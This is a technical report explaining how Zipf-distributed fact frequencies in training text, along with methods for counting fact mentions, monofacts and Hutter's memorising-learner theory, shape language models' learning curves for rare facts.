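# How Zipf-distributed fact frequencies shape language-model learning curves for rare facts

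## Facts, frequencies and learning curves: the background

Large language models learn most of their factual knowledge from text, which states some facts far more often than others. Many pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, while perhaps two or three record where a minor composer went to school. How often a fact occurs strongly influences when a model learns it, and whether it learns it at all. Research on the subject combines an old observation from linguistics, that a few words make up much of any text and most words rarely appear, with a newer one from machine learning, that a model's average error falls along a smooth and predictable curve as the model grows and trains on more text.

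### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix a vocabulary of tokens before training, commonly some tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand, and a program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from that vocabulary. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which has roughly 100,000 words, at about 125,000 tokens. The count depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a large model of the same name, gives the model's training text as 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. For questions about facts, a better measure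 of data is fact mentions, the number of times the text states a fact.

Suppose a training document contains "The birthplace of Dante was" and the next token is "Florence". If the model gave "Florence" probability p, its loss at that position is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability near 1 gives a loss near zero. Lower loss means a better prediction. Developers track the average loss over all positions in a text, most of which have nothing to do with facts about people.

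The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. In one training step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text, an algorithm works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and a second algorithm shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch typically contains one to ten million tokens. Avesani and colleagues estimate that one batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold about 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy*. Training has no special treatment for facts. The model gets better at predicting "Florence" only because doing so lowers the loss, and a fact that appears once in a trillion tokens contributes almost nothing to the average loss.

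Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses text in bulk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, illustrates the current scale with a large open model that has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, with much more targeted material for skills such as mathematics and following instructions. Fact frequencies matter mainly in pretraining because the model is trained on most of its text then.

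### What counts as a fact

In this report, a fact links a subject, an attribute and a value, such as Dante, birthplace and Florence, and cannot be worked out from other facts. Someone who knows that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Tuscany can work out that he was born in Tuscany, so a right answer about Tuscany is poor evidence of a stored fact. For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) built training text about invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a home city, none of which can be worked out from the others.

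Zucchet and colleagues also separated knowing a fact from remembering a sentence. A model that can only finish the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a string of words, whereas one that knows the fact names Paris however the question is worded. To test for this knowledge, they checked their models on biographies worded in ways that the training text had never used for that person.

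An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the training text, whatever the wording. A fact's frequency is its share of all exposures. Common facts form the head of the frequency distribution and rare ones the tail.

A model can also give a right answer without having stored it, for example by reading an encyclopedia entry on Dante that the user pasted in or the model looked up. Closed-book recall means answering from the parameters alone. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured the gap with nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They took questions that people had typed into Google, kept those whose answers they could find in that text, and put them to the models with and without a relevant passage of about 200 words. One model with 1.9 billion parameters gave an exactly matching answer to about 20% of the questions closed-book and 47% with the passage.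 Closed-book accuracy was also more than twice as high for questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as for those whose answers appeared in one to five. Supplying the passage weakened this dependence on frequency but did not remove it.

The smallest models in that study, at 561 million parameters, showed no such rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise. But these models answered only 2 to 3% of the questions correctly even when given the passage, so they may have been unable to answer questions. A closed-book score depends on both what a model has stored and its skill at producing an answer, and in weak models poor answering skill can hide what is stored.

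### Zipf's law and the straight line

In a large English text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Exact fractions would give 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and", so "of" fits the pattern well and "and" less well. The French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup described the pattern in 1916, and the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf made it famous.

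In its general form the law gives the k-th most common item the frequency

f(k) = C / k^s

where C is a constant and s, the Zipf exponent, sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. The halving pattern is the case s = 1. There the thousandth item has a thousandth of the frequency of the first. With s = 0.6 it has about a sixty-third, and with s = 1.5 about one part in 32,000. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, cite a range of about 0.6 to 1.5 for the exponents that researchers commonly find in language. If s is 1 or less, the frequencies of an endless list do not add up to a finite total, so in that case the law can only describe a list that stops somewhere.

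English word use is extremely concentrated, with 0.3% of distinct words accounting for half of all running words, according to a figure in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*. The same study uses the term "near-Zipfian" because real word counts deviate from Zipf's formula at both ends. For instance, the most common words are less frequent than it predicts. Facts may not have the same Zipf exponent as words, so researchers have to measure fact frequencies separately.

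On ordinary axes a Zipf curve is almost useless to look at. It drops from a spike to a flat line, and all the detail of the tail disappears into that line. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log f(k) = log C − s · log k

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −s. So if both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step standing for a multiplication by ten, the law appears as a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. The same goes for any power law, that is, any relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

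Reading the exponent off such a plot can give the wrong value. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, plotted their histogram on log-log axes and fitted a line by least squares. The line gave 2.26, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.02, while a formula that uses each value directly gave 2.500. Newman's exponent describes how many items have a given size, and converts to the rank exponent as s = 1/(2.5 − 1), or 0.67. The faulty fit implies 0.79, which underestimates the frequency of the millionth item, relative to the first, by a factor of nearly six. The error comes from the tail of the histogram, where each bin holds few items and the counts are noisy.

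### Learning curves and their axes

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of learning. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needs to memorize lists of nonsense syllables. For language models, the horizontal axis can be training steps, the amount of training data or model size.

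Researchers produce a learning curve over training steps by testing copies of a single model saved as it trains. They produce a curve over data by training separate models on different amounts of text, and a curve over model size by varying the number of parameters while holding the text fixed. DeepSeek's two V4 models come close to this last case. They have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and they trained on nearly the same amount of text, 33 and 32 trillion tokens respectively. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to its size, but it achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget.

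The term "learning curve" is used inconsistently. Viering and Loog reserve it for performance plotted against the amount of training data and call performance plotted against training steps a "training curve", but they note that many people in machine learning call the second plot a "learning curve". *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls the first an "observation" curve and the second an "iteration" curve. The safest way to tell which is meant is to check the horizontal axis.

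If a model sees each text only once, the amount of text it has read is proportional to the number of training steps. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that the learning curves over steps and over data are then the same curve with a rescaled axis, and gives GPT-3 as a case where this very nearly holds. Curves over model size cannot be obtained by rescaling in this way.

Repeated text breaks the equivalence. The Pythia models, a research family of different sizes, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), that is just under one pass over their training collection, the Pile, but about one and a half passes over the deduplicated version, which holds 207 billion tokens. With the deduplicated version, the last third of training repeats facts the model has already seen and adds no new ones. Even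 in a single pass, the model sees a common fact many times because many different documents state it.

Fact recall also doesn't quite fit the usual meaning of a learning curve. Learning curves in machine learning normally measure performance on new data, as Viering and Loog stress, whereas Ebbinghaus tested people on the same syllables they had studied. A question about Dante's birthplace falls between the two, because its wording may be new to the model, but the model can't work out the answer if the training text never stated it.

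### Scaling laws, and the trouble with single facts

When researchers plot average loss against data or model size on log-log axes, they tend to get a straight line, a relationship called a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known early account in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. They found that loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, as long as data was plentiful, and to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of data, as long as the model was large enough. Because the exponents are small, loss falls steadily but slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss by adding data would take about 1,500 times as much text.

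Those formulas let the loss approach zero, which is impossible because no model can predict every word a writer will choose. The more usual form today, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor. The loss equals L∞ + A·C^−α, where C is model size, data or computation and L∞ is the loss that remains however large C gets. Only the loss above the floor follows the straight line. The book treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. A line fitted at 23 billion tokens may therefore not hold for a model trained on 33 trillion.

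An average loss can fall smoothly even when the individual losses do not. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with s = 1.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many pieces of knowledge. The loss on facts should fall more abruptly, since a model can't work out that Dante was born in Florence from the other things it learns. But a model that has learned only that Dante was Italian will favour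 Italian cities, so its loss on "Florence" will fall somewhat before it learns his birthplace.

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compares models of various designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones.

The average loss declines smoothly enough for a single exponent to describe it, while individual facts go from unknown to known, with rare facts learned last or never. Hutter offers a way to reconcile the two: a learner that only remembers the items it has seen will still have a power-law learning curve if the items follow Zipf's law with s above 1. Whether this result applies to facts in a language model depends first on how often real text states them.

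## How often facts appear in training text

Word frequencies are a poor guide to how often facts appear, although they are the best-documented case of Zipf's law. The most common English words, such as "the" and "of", state no facts on their own, and the steepness of the word-frequency curve depends partly on grammar. In *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, the Zipf exponent for words is 1.62, compared with roughly 1.0 to 1.2 in English. Pashto words often change form to mark grammar, which produces many rare forms. Translating an English encyclopedia into Pashto would therefore make its word-frequency curve steeper without changing the facts it contains.

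The same fact can also be worded in many ways. A page can include the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", call Dante a Florentine by birth, or use "he was born there" three sentences after naming the city. Researchers therefore have to infer mentions of a fact from the text, and more accurate methods take more effort.

### Counting fact mentions

The easiest way to estimate how often facts appear is to count names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang et al., 2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public, adding together variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". The counts have the long tail that Zipf's law describes, with China appearing 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. But they don't show how often the text states a particular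 fact about a country. A page about Luxembourg's banks adds to Luxembourg's count even if it never gives the country's area or capital.

Name counts are especially poor at predicting whether models know rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared them with counts of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Across all the questions, both counts were correlated with how often models answered correctly. Name counts were no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

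The usual approach is to count co-occurrences, the places where the subject and value of a fact appear together. For Dante's birthplace, Kandpal and colleagues looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They first ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and attaches a database identifier to each, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

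The count depends on how close together the two names must appear. Christoph and colleagues require both in the same sentence, after reducing words to their dictionary forms and allowing for aliases such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". Their rule misses "He was born in Florence" when Dante's name is in the sentence before. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which describes a way of rewarding models for factual answers, instead searches for the main words of both names within a fixed number of tokens. A whole-document search, as in Kandpal's work and in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), catches more real mentions and more accidental ones. It also mixes counts from languages that share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the two languages share one count, while the Chinese names for the same places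 rarely appear in other languages.

All these methods ignore the relation between the two names. Florence was both Dante's birthplace and the city that exiled him, so a count of documents containing both names counts the two facts together.

Entity annotation identifies who or what a text refers to more accurately than string search does. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens. They started from the hyperlinks that human editors had added, ran an entity linker to find names without links, and then used coreference resolution to work out what expressions such as "the team" or "their" refer to. The annotations distinguish "Buffalo" the football team from "Buffalo" the city, and cover about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. Only coreference resolution found at least 82 million of these mentions, a fifth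 of the total, and a search for full names would miss many of them. When the annotations were used to retrieve passages about an entity, more than 97% of the passages were correct, even in long lists of results, compared with as few as 27% for string search.

*AFCS* (2026) describes a program that extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. In a check of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct, and the program found 87.6% of the facts in the articles. Only 35% of the extracted facts came from ordinary prose, while 45% came from tables, infoboxes and lists, where a simpler extractor that ignored page structure found fewer than half of the facts. This gives a good inventory of facts, but someone still has to count how often the rest of the web repeats each one.

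### How reliable the counts are

Kandpal and colleagues tested their method on 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA. For each pair, they read one randomly chosen document that the method had matched to it. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained only part of what was needed, such as the name of a building's architect but not the other detail in the question. The remaining 40% did not help. A count of 30 documents may therefore include only about ten that state the fact.

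Errors of this size affect the Zipf exponent less than they affect the counts. If a third of the matches are real at every frequency, every count is three times its true value, and the curve on log-log axes moves up without changing slope. The slope changes only if the error rate varies with frequency. It probably does, because two famous names often share a page by chance, which inflates the count of an obscure fact that links them.

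The data also lack the far end of the tail, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero. They judged that a zero was probably a linking mistake. That is reasonable for trivia, but it also removes any fact that the corpus never states.

Models do learn from the documents being counted. Kandpal and colleagues deleted the matched documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model, which did worse on the questions that had many matches before the deletion. Although they sampled only 100 questions from each frequency band, the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, because so many pages mention both names in a famous pair.

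### The same facts in every corpus

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five corpora: ROOTS, the Pile, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. They then ranked the questions by document count in each corpus and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest, 0.87 to 0.91, all involved Wikipedia, and the other four corpora correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher.

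A fact that is rare in one corpus tends to be rare in the others, so adding another web corpus mostly adds mentions of the same facts, with far more for common facts than for rare ones. The evidence comes only from trivia questions, many of them about things that the training text mentions between 100 and 100,000 times. A specialised collection, such as court records or botanical surveys, could still hold many facts that trivia questions don't cover.

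### Measured exponents, and where one exponent fails

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted Zipf's law to 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, and found s = 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.30). Fitting a line on log-log axes can give the wrong slope, as Newman's test showed, but here a maximum-likelihood estimate was almost the same, at 1.24. At s = 1.23, a concept ten times further down the frequency ranking is about 17 times rarer. The whole interval is above 1, and Hutter's power-law learning curve requires s > 1.

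This measurement is still indirect, because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of the models they tested and used the scholarly literature as a stand-in, and because a concept such as malaria prevention covers many separate facts. The source of the number is also unclear, since 1.23 is given in the text as the value for all 65,026 concepts but labeled in a table as a fit to 24 topics.

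A single exponent also doesn't capture how much the slope changes along the list. Smith and colleagues fitted the exponent over a moving window and got about 1.0 among broad fields and about 3 to 4 among niche topics, so the line on log-log axes bends downwards instead of staying straight. This makes a large difference for rare items. At s = 1.23, a concept a hundred times further down the list is about 290 times rarer, whereas at s = 3 it is a million times rarer.

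Small samples distort the curve in the opposite direction. *A Zipf's Law-based Text Generation Approach for Addressing Imbalance in Entity Extraction* (2022) reports that 5,159 of 6,156 distinct entities (83.8%) in a set of labelled résumés occurred only once. Zipf's law fitted the full list poorly, with an R² of 0.75 where 1 is a perfect fit, but R² rose to 0.95 when the entities that occurred once were removed. Because those entities all have the same count, they form a flat line at the bottom of the plot. Some may be a thousand times rarer than others in the world at large, but a small sample cannot show the difference.

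The best-known correction to Zipf's law comes from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who added a constant q to the rank:

f(k) = C / (k + q)^s

With q = 0, the Zipf-Mandelbrot formula is Zipf's law. A positive q flattens the head of the curve, which brings the formula closer to real word counts. The steepness of the log-log curve at rank k is s·k/(k + q). With s = 1.23 and q = 10, it is 0.11 at rank 1, 0.62 at rank 10 and 1.22 at rank 1,000. The steepness approaches s as k grows but never exceeds it, so the formula with s = 1.23 cannot produce the exponents of 3 or 4 among niche topics. Those exponents require either a much larger s together with a very large q, or a separate exponent for the tail.

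### New facts keep appearing

As a text gets longer, new words keep turning up, but ever more slowly. Heaps's law describes this with the formula

V = K · D^β

where V is the number of distinct items and D is the length of the text, counted in words or, for facts, in fact mentions. K and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. For English words β is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, ten times as much text contains about three times as many distinct words.

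Heaps's law follows from Zipf's when s is above 1. In D mentions, the item of rank k appears about D·C/k^s times. This number is at least 1 for ranks up to (C·D)^(1/s), so roughly that many distinct items have appeared. V therefore grows as D^(1/s), and β = 1/s. For concepts with s = 1.23, β is 0.81, and ten times as much text contains about 6.5 times as many distinct concepts. With s = 3, it contains only 2.2 times as many. The β measured for words corresponds to an s between 1.7 and 2.5, well above the usual estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 for English words, which is another sign that the tail is steeper than the head.

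### Facts that appear exactly once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the term "monofact" for a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The number of monofacts divided by the total number of fact mentions is the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the probability that the next fact mentioned is new. The estimate works because, if one mention is removed at random, its fact is absent from the remaining data only when it is a monofact. The share of mentions that are monofacts therefore estimates how often a fresh mention would be new.

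Under Heaps's law with exponent β, a corpus with D mentions of V distinct facts gains new facts at a rate of β·V/D per mention. The Good-Turing estimate of the same rate is the number of facts seen once divided by D. Setting the two equal gives β·V facts seen once, so a fraction β of all distinct facts are monofacts, however large the corpus. Kalai and Vempala note that a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once in Zipfian data even as data sets grow. But monofacts make up a smaller share of all mentions as D increases.

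At s = 1.23, about 81% of distinct facts would be monofacts. The résumé data is close to this share, though it is a single small sample. The share probably varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala expect few monofacts among research article titles, because authors and indexes repeat the titles. They expect more in sources such as public meeting notes, which can contain unremarkable facts that no other page mentions.

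Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must produce false statements at a rate close to the share of mentions that are monofacts. The proof does not cover arithmetic and other subjects where a model can work out the answer. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with very simple models trained on film data. As they raised the monofact share from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

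In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that monofacts also have a benefit. Scientific discoveries are true statements missing from the training data, so a model can produce them only by giving probability to statements it has not seen. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on known materials and tested whether the models could name materials that entered a database later. They counted a combination of chemical elements as a monofact if it occurred in only one training example. Because they set the share of monofacts themselves, from 0% to 100%, the study does not estimate how common monofacts are in natural text.

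Models discovered more new materials as the monofact share rose. With sixteen attempts per material, one model found 21.3% of the new materials at a share of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. A similar experiment with DNA sequences showed the same trend, and the effect remained when Uzunoglu and colleagues held the number of distinct element combinations fixed. False answers also rose when the test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training data. A higher monofact share increased discoveries when models trained on the data once, but not after three or five passes over the same examples.

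### Why the distribution has this shape

Zipf explained his law by least effort, arguing that speakers prefer to reuse a few words while listeners need enough different words to understand what is meant. Other explanations rely only on probability. One derivation of Mandelbrot's formula assumes that all symbol sequences of the same length are equally likely. Each longer sequence is then rarer, but there are more of them, and the two effects combine into a power law. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) points out that the assumption is false for English, where "e" is about 170 times as common as "z", and that nobody has yet derived Zipf's law rigorously.

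A similar balance may apply to facts, because knowledge divides into fields, topics and subtopics. Suppose every topic splits into ten narrower ones. If the ten together get as many mentions as their parent, each gets a tenth as many, and the exponent s is 1. If the ten together get 59% as many mentions as their parent, s is 1.23, and if they get 1%, s is 3. On this account, the steep tail in the scholarly data means that total attention falls quickly as topics become very narrow.

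Copying could have the same effect, because writers are more likely to encounter and repeat a fact that already appears on many pages, which makes common facts more common still. Mixing may contribute too, because a web corpus pools texts about very different subjects. A pool of many distributions with widely spread typical frequencies can come close to Zipf's law even if none of them follows it alone. None of these mechanisms determines the exponent s without a further assumption, such as the 59% above, so researchers have to estimate s from counts.

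## From fact frequencies to a learning curve

Given an estimate of s, we can work out how recall improves with more text if the learner is simple enough. Hutter uses about the simplest learner possible, which stores every fact it sees, recalls it perfectly from then on, and fails on any fact it has not seen. No language model learns this well from one exposure, but the simplification ensures that only the fact frequencies can shape the curve.

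### The sum over facts

Suppose each fact mention is an independent random draw from a list in which fact i has frequency p_i. The probability that D draws all miss fact i is (1 − p_i)^D. The learner fails on the next mention if that mention states fact i, which has probability p_i, and all D earlier mentions missed it. Adding up over all facts gives the expected error:

E(D) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^D

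This error, E(D), is the unseen mass. Hutter notes that the setup is formally equivalent to one that Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. If the learner guesses at random among ten possible values whenever it meets an unknown fact, it gets a tenth of those facts right on average, so the error falls to 0.9·E(D) and the curve keeps its shape.

The formula assumes that mentions of a fact are independent, which fails when several are on the same page. A biography of Dante may give his birthplace in the first line, in a table and again in the last paragraph, and a corpus without that page lacks all three mentions. D in this formula is therefore closer to the number of separate pages that state facts than to the total number of mentions.

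If m facts are all equally common, each has frequency 1/m and the sum simplifies to (1 − 1/m)^D, which is approximately e^(−D/m). With a million such facts, 37% remain unseen after a million mentions and 0.7% after five million. This exponential curve falls quickly to near zero, unlike the scaling laws for real models.

When facts have unequal frequencies, each frequency adds an exponential with its own decay rate, and the learning curve is their sum, which Hutter calls a superposition. The terms for common facts dominate the curve at first but decay fast, and then the terms for rarer facts take over. At any D, the single fact that contributes most has a frequency of about 1/D, because much more common facts have almost certainly turned up already and much rarer ones hardly ever come up.

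### Three tiers of facts

Take a world with 1,000 common facts that share 50% of all mentions, 100,000 uncommon facts that share 30%, and 10 million rare facts that share 20%. A given common fact then accounts for one mention in 2,000, an uncommon fact for one in about 333,000, and a rare fact for one in 50 million. The unseen mass is

E(D) ≈ 0.5·e^(−D/2,000) + 0.3·e^(−D/333,000) + 0.2·e^(−D/50,000,000)

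| Fact mentions (D) | From common facts | From uncommon facts | From rare facts | Unseen mass | Share of all facts met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.009% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.291 | 0.200 | 0.494 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.422 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.196 | 0.211 | 2.9% |
| 3 million | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 6.8% |
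| 100 million | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 87% |

After 10,000 mentions, the learner has seen nearly all the common facts and few of the others. The unseen mass then stops falling quickly, and doubling the data to 20,000 mentions lowers it only from 0.494 to 0.482. It falls quickly again once D reaches the hundreds of thousands, then stalls a second time near 0.19, where doubling the data from 3 million to 6 million mentions lowers it from 0.188 to 0.177.

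Someone who stopped at 20,000 mentions might conclude that the learner had reached its limit, although more data would remove most of the remaining error. The learner processes every mention the same way, from the first to the ten-millionth, and the stalls come entirely from the gaps between the tiers.

### Why a Zipf distribution hides the steps

The learner encounters facts of the same frequency at different times. The proportion it has yet to encounter falls from 90% to 10% as the data grows about 22-fold, so each step in the curve is a long ramp. The stalls between ramps are visible in the example because the frequencies of neighbouring tiers differ by a factor of 150 or more.

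A Zipf distribution has no such gaps. With s = 1.23, the value that Smith and colleagues measured for scholarly concepts, the most common fact is 2.3 times as frequent as the second, and the thousandth is about 0.1% more frequent than the next. Neighbouring ramps almost coincide. At any D, some facts have a frequency near 1/D, and the learner is just starting to encounter them.

The slope of the resulting curve takes three steps to work out:

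1. As in the derivation of Heaps's law, D mentions take the learner down to about rank k* = (C·D)^(1/s). It has met most facts above this rank and few below it.
2. The unseen mass is therefore roughly the total frequency of all facts beyond k*, which is C/(s − 1) · k*^(−(s−1)) when s is above 1.
3. Substituting k* makes the unseen mass proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s).

Hutter writes the Zipf exponent as α + 1, so in his notation the result is α/(1 + α). His more careful calculation replaces the sum with an integral, which keeps the exponent and adds a constant close to 1. For artificial data, the predicted slope is 0.5 when s = 2 and 0.091 when s = 1.1. The power laws he fitted matched these predictions closely except at very small D.

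The slope is very sensitive to s when s is close to 1. Halving the unseen mass takes 4 times as much data at s = 2, 8 times at s = 1.5, 41 times at s = 1.23 and about 2,000 times at s = 1.1. Smith and colleagues found exponents of 3 to 4 among niche topics, so the curve would steepen if a learner reached that tail.

A power-law curve is weak evidence of Zipf's law, though. Hutter shows that the error is still close to 1/D when frequencies fall exponentially with rank, which is steeper than any Zipf distribution. A slope well below 1 is more informative, and researchers usually observe one.

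Two refinements do not change the slope. In a single run, the learner gets each mention either right or wrong, so its errors are a string of zeros and ones, but their average over all mentions so far forms a smooth curve with the same exponent. Text also contains contradictions, such as pages that give Dante the wrong birthplace. Hutter modelled such errors as noisy labels. With squared error, the loss above the unavoidable noise still has the Zipf slope.

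Other theories also predict this exponent. For example, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives it from a model of how data clusters, in which networks learn many units gradually and in parallel. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the same formula, as used in Michaud and colleagues' quanta model, usually underestimates how fast real networks improve with more data or training steps.

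### When one exposure is not enough

Now suppose that a model recalls a fact only after τ exposures, where τ is the exposure threshold. Michaud and colleagues made this assumption for what they call quanta, discrete units of knowledge or skill. A fact of frequency p has about D·p exposures, so the last fact learned is the one for which D·p = τ. The frequency cutoff is τ/D, and under Zipf's law the last rank learned is proportional to

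(D/τ)^(1/s)

The unrecalled mass is then proportional to (D/τ)^(−(s−1)/s). A model that must see a fact 100 times to recall it needs 100 times as much data as Hutter's learner to reach the same unrecalled mass. On log-log axes, this shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope, so the scaling exponent doesn't depend on τ, and experiments have to measure τ separately.

A high threshold makes recall of each fact rise more abruptly. With τ = 1, the data must grow 22-fold to take a fact from a 10% to a 90% chance of recall. With τ = 100, it must grow only about 1.3-fold, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a count of 100 than in a count of one. In the three-tier world, the ramps would become abrupt steps. Under Zipf's law with s = 1.23, average recall would still rise smoothly beyond the first handful of facts, because the frequencies of neighbouring ranks differ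 by less than a factor of 1.3.

### Counting facts or counting mentions

The unseen mass weights each fact by how often text mentions it, so one minus the unseen mass is frequency-weighted recall. Per-fact recall counts every fact equally, and the two can differ widely. After 10,000 mentions in the three-tier world, frequency-weighted recall is 51% and per-fact recall is 0.06%. After 3 million mentions, they are 81% and 6.8%.

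Raising the threshold τ greatly reduces the number of facts learned but lowers frequency-weighted recall much less. With an infinite Zipf list, s = 1.23 and a billion fact mentions, a learner that needs one exposure per fact learns facts down to about rank 5.7 million and has a frequency-weighted recall of about 98%. A learner that needs 100 exposures gets down to only about rank 134,000, which is 42 times fewer facts, but its frequency-weighted recall is still about 94%.

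More data also improves the two measures at different rates. At s = 1.23, ten times as much text lets the learner recall about 6.5 times as many facts, but the unrecalled mass falls by only 35%. The improvement will be obvious to a genealogist but barely noticeable to someone who asks about famous people.

Neither measure need match real use. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, separates the frequencies in training from the frequencies in use. If q_i is the share of questions about fact i, recall after D training mentions is

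Σ q_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^D]

Setting q_i equal to p_i gives frequency-weighted recall, and making every q_i the same gives per-fact recall. A test set of questions sampled evenly from a database approximately measures per-fact recall, regardless of which facts the model's users ask about.

Novikov then fixes the frequencies in use and finds the training frequencies that give the highest recall. In an example with four situations that arise 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, a learner with only two training examples does best if both are drawn from the two most common situations. With 20 examples, the best mix is nearly even, and an equal mix gives 99.7% recall, compared with 97.6% for a mix that copies the frequencies in use. Extra exposures to rare facts therefore help only when there are enough training examples to cover the common ones. Novikov assumes that one example is enough to learn a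 situation, as Hutter does for facts. If learning took more than one, more training examples would be needed before the extra exposures helped.

### Where the power law ends

The power law requires an infinite list of facts and s above 1. Any finite list has a rarest fact, with frequency p_min. Once D is well beyond 1/p_min, the unseen mass falls as e^(−D·p_min), which is faster than any power law. In the three-tier world, this faster decline starts at around 50 million mentions, and by 300 million the unseen mass is about 0.0005.

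When the list of facts is finite, the learner improves with more data at s = 1, even though the exponent (s − 1)/s is zero. *Physics of Skill Learning* notes that a zero exponent, in its case for model size, clearly disagrees with observation. For 10 million facts, the unseen mass is about 0.55 after 10,000 mentions, 0.41 after 100,000, 0.27 after a million and 0.14 after 10 million. Each of these tenfold increases in data removes about 0.14, so the curve over this range is straight when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. After a billion mentions, almost nothing remains unseen.

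Hutter's test on real text ran into this limit. He took the first 20,469 words of "book1", a file in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing compression programs. The word frequencies followed Zipf's law closely, with s near 1, and more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. He then calculated the memorising learner's learning curve for any task that requires recalling a label for each word.

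A power law fitted the curve reasonably well up to about 1,000 words. Beyond that, the true error fell faster than the fitted line. The words that occur once all have the same measured frequency, 1 in 20,469, so they behave like the bottom tier in the three-tier example. Because no words are rarer than these, the decline becomes exponential.

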